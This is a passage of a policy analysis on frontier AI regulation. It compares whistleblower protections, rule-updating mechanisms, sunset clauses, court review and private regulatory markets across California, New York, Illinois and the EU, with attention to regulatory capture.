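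Whistleblower protection is cheaper, and it gives officials facts that a lab's management would rather keep private. California and Illinois forbid labs from punishing employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In California, once an employee has shown that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But these protections cover only employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on a product team who discovers a problem has to rely on general whistleblower law. New York's AI law has no section on whistleblowers.

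### Changing the rules

A rule about frontier models will go out of date, and whoever controls the updates can strengthen it, weaken it or leave it outdated. California's Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the state's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. It must consider the views of academics, industry and the open-source community, among others, and prefer definitions that outsiders can verify. Any change then requires the legislature to act. Agencies in New York and Illinois will also recommend updates each year, starting in 2028 and 2029 respectively. This process costs little and is public, but a lab that likes the existing rule needs only to persuade legislators to do nothing.

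Rulemaking by an agency is faster. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the powers of New York's Department of Financial Services as broad. A new office there can make rules to implement the law and consider requiring labs to report or publish more information, such as what happened after an incident. The law's examples all concern information, so the office probably can't set a maximum level of risk. But it could stop a lab from satisfying the law with an uninformative document. This makes New York's law the hardest of the three to reduce to a formality, at least on disclosure.

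The EU's experience suggests that a power to update may go unused. Under Article 51, the European Commission has to amend the compute threshold when necessary to keep up with technology, and it can do so without new legislation. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany were pressing in July 2025 for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the May 2023 paper, also supported a revision, along with a way for companies to contest their classification. By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a revision. Governments with companies to protect and an expert worried about catastrophe both wanted the threshold changed, so lobbying for an exemption can coincide with good advice.

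A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This defends against entry-barrier capture, because a rule that mostly protects large firms can't stay in force just because legislators neglect it. It is a poor defence against corrosive capture, because a company that wants to get rid of the law only has to delay the renewal vote rather than win a vote for repeal. California's and New York's laws have no expiry date. Instead of letting a whole law expire, a legislature could let only the compute threshold expire and have a default figure replace it, so that inaction would not leave the public without a rule.

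Court review forces an agency to give reasons, which makes it harder for the agency to favour one company quietly. It also takes time and money, and labs have plenty of both. If only regulated companies can challenge a decision, the threat of review will push the agency only towards leniency. Ayres and Braithwaite's third right would correct this by letting a public-interest group take the agency's place in court.

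### Private regulators

Under Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's proposal for regulatory markets, a government would set outcomes, such as a maximum acceptable level of risk, and licensed private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of reaching them. Every AI developer covered by the law would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, whose licence the government could withdraw. In theory, this combines public goals with private expertise and leaves no single agency for the labs to win over.

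Ball keeps the competition but makes participation voluntary and rewards it with protection from some lawsuits. Private bodies would certify that a developer met a heightened standard of care, and they could differ in cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Ball doubts that a conventional agency could adapt quickly enough. He also thinks private bodies could pass safety information between labs that competition law might stop the labs from sharing directly.

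The obvious objection is that the regulators would compete by being lenient. Suppose two of them offer the same legal protection, but one requires $5 million of safety work a year and the other $20 million. A developer that cares only about profit will choose the first, and the second will have to relax its requirements or close. Ball's safeguards against this race to the bottom and the payment scheme that Bova and colleagues recommend both work only if the government can recognise lax oversight. The government would therefore still need experts, though fewer than if it did all the work itself.

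A voluntary scheme can also require only so much of labs. If protection from lawsuits is worth $20 million a year to a lab, the lab won't accept duties that cost $30 million, however worthwhile they are. Labs would accept more expensive duties if courts awarded larger damages, so Ball's plan works best where liability is already a serious threat. The plan could also hurt small firms. Although no start-up would have to buy a certificate, one that couldn't afford it would face lawsuits from which its largest competitors were protected.

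None of the three state laws licenses private regulators, although the Illinois audit could be an early step towards a market for them.

### Remedies that work against each other

Exempting small firms protects competition, but it also leaves start-ups with little reason to follow an agency's work or complain when the agency gets too close to the labs. Tripartism could fill part of this gap by paying someone else to monitor the agency.

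Giving the regulator discretion creates a more serious conflict. If officials can tighten the rules as models improve, a lab can't rely on an outdated statute to keep its duties light. But that power also gives labs more reason to influence the regulator. For a lab that earns $2 billion a year from its most advanced models, an office that can only request another report may cost a few hundred thousand dollars, while one that can delay a release by three months could cost up to $500 million. The second office could also do the same to a rival. The lab would therefore have good reason to spend far more on lobbying that office, and to offer its officials better jobs when they leave.

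A legislature can reduce this conflict by deciding separately who is covered and what they have to do. It could write the exemption for small firms into the statute and let the agency tighten duties only for larger companies. Officials could then respond to new dangers, but no lab could persuade them to extend an expensive requirement to a start-up. New York's law roughly follows this approach, though most of the discretion it gives its office is over disclosure.

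The drawback is that the agency can't act quickly if a small developer builds something dangerous. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies may eventually pose significant catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law.
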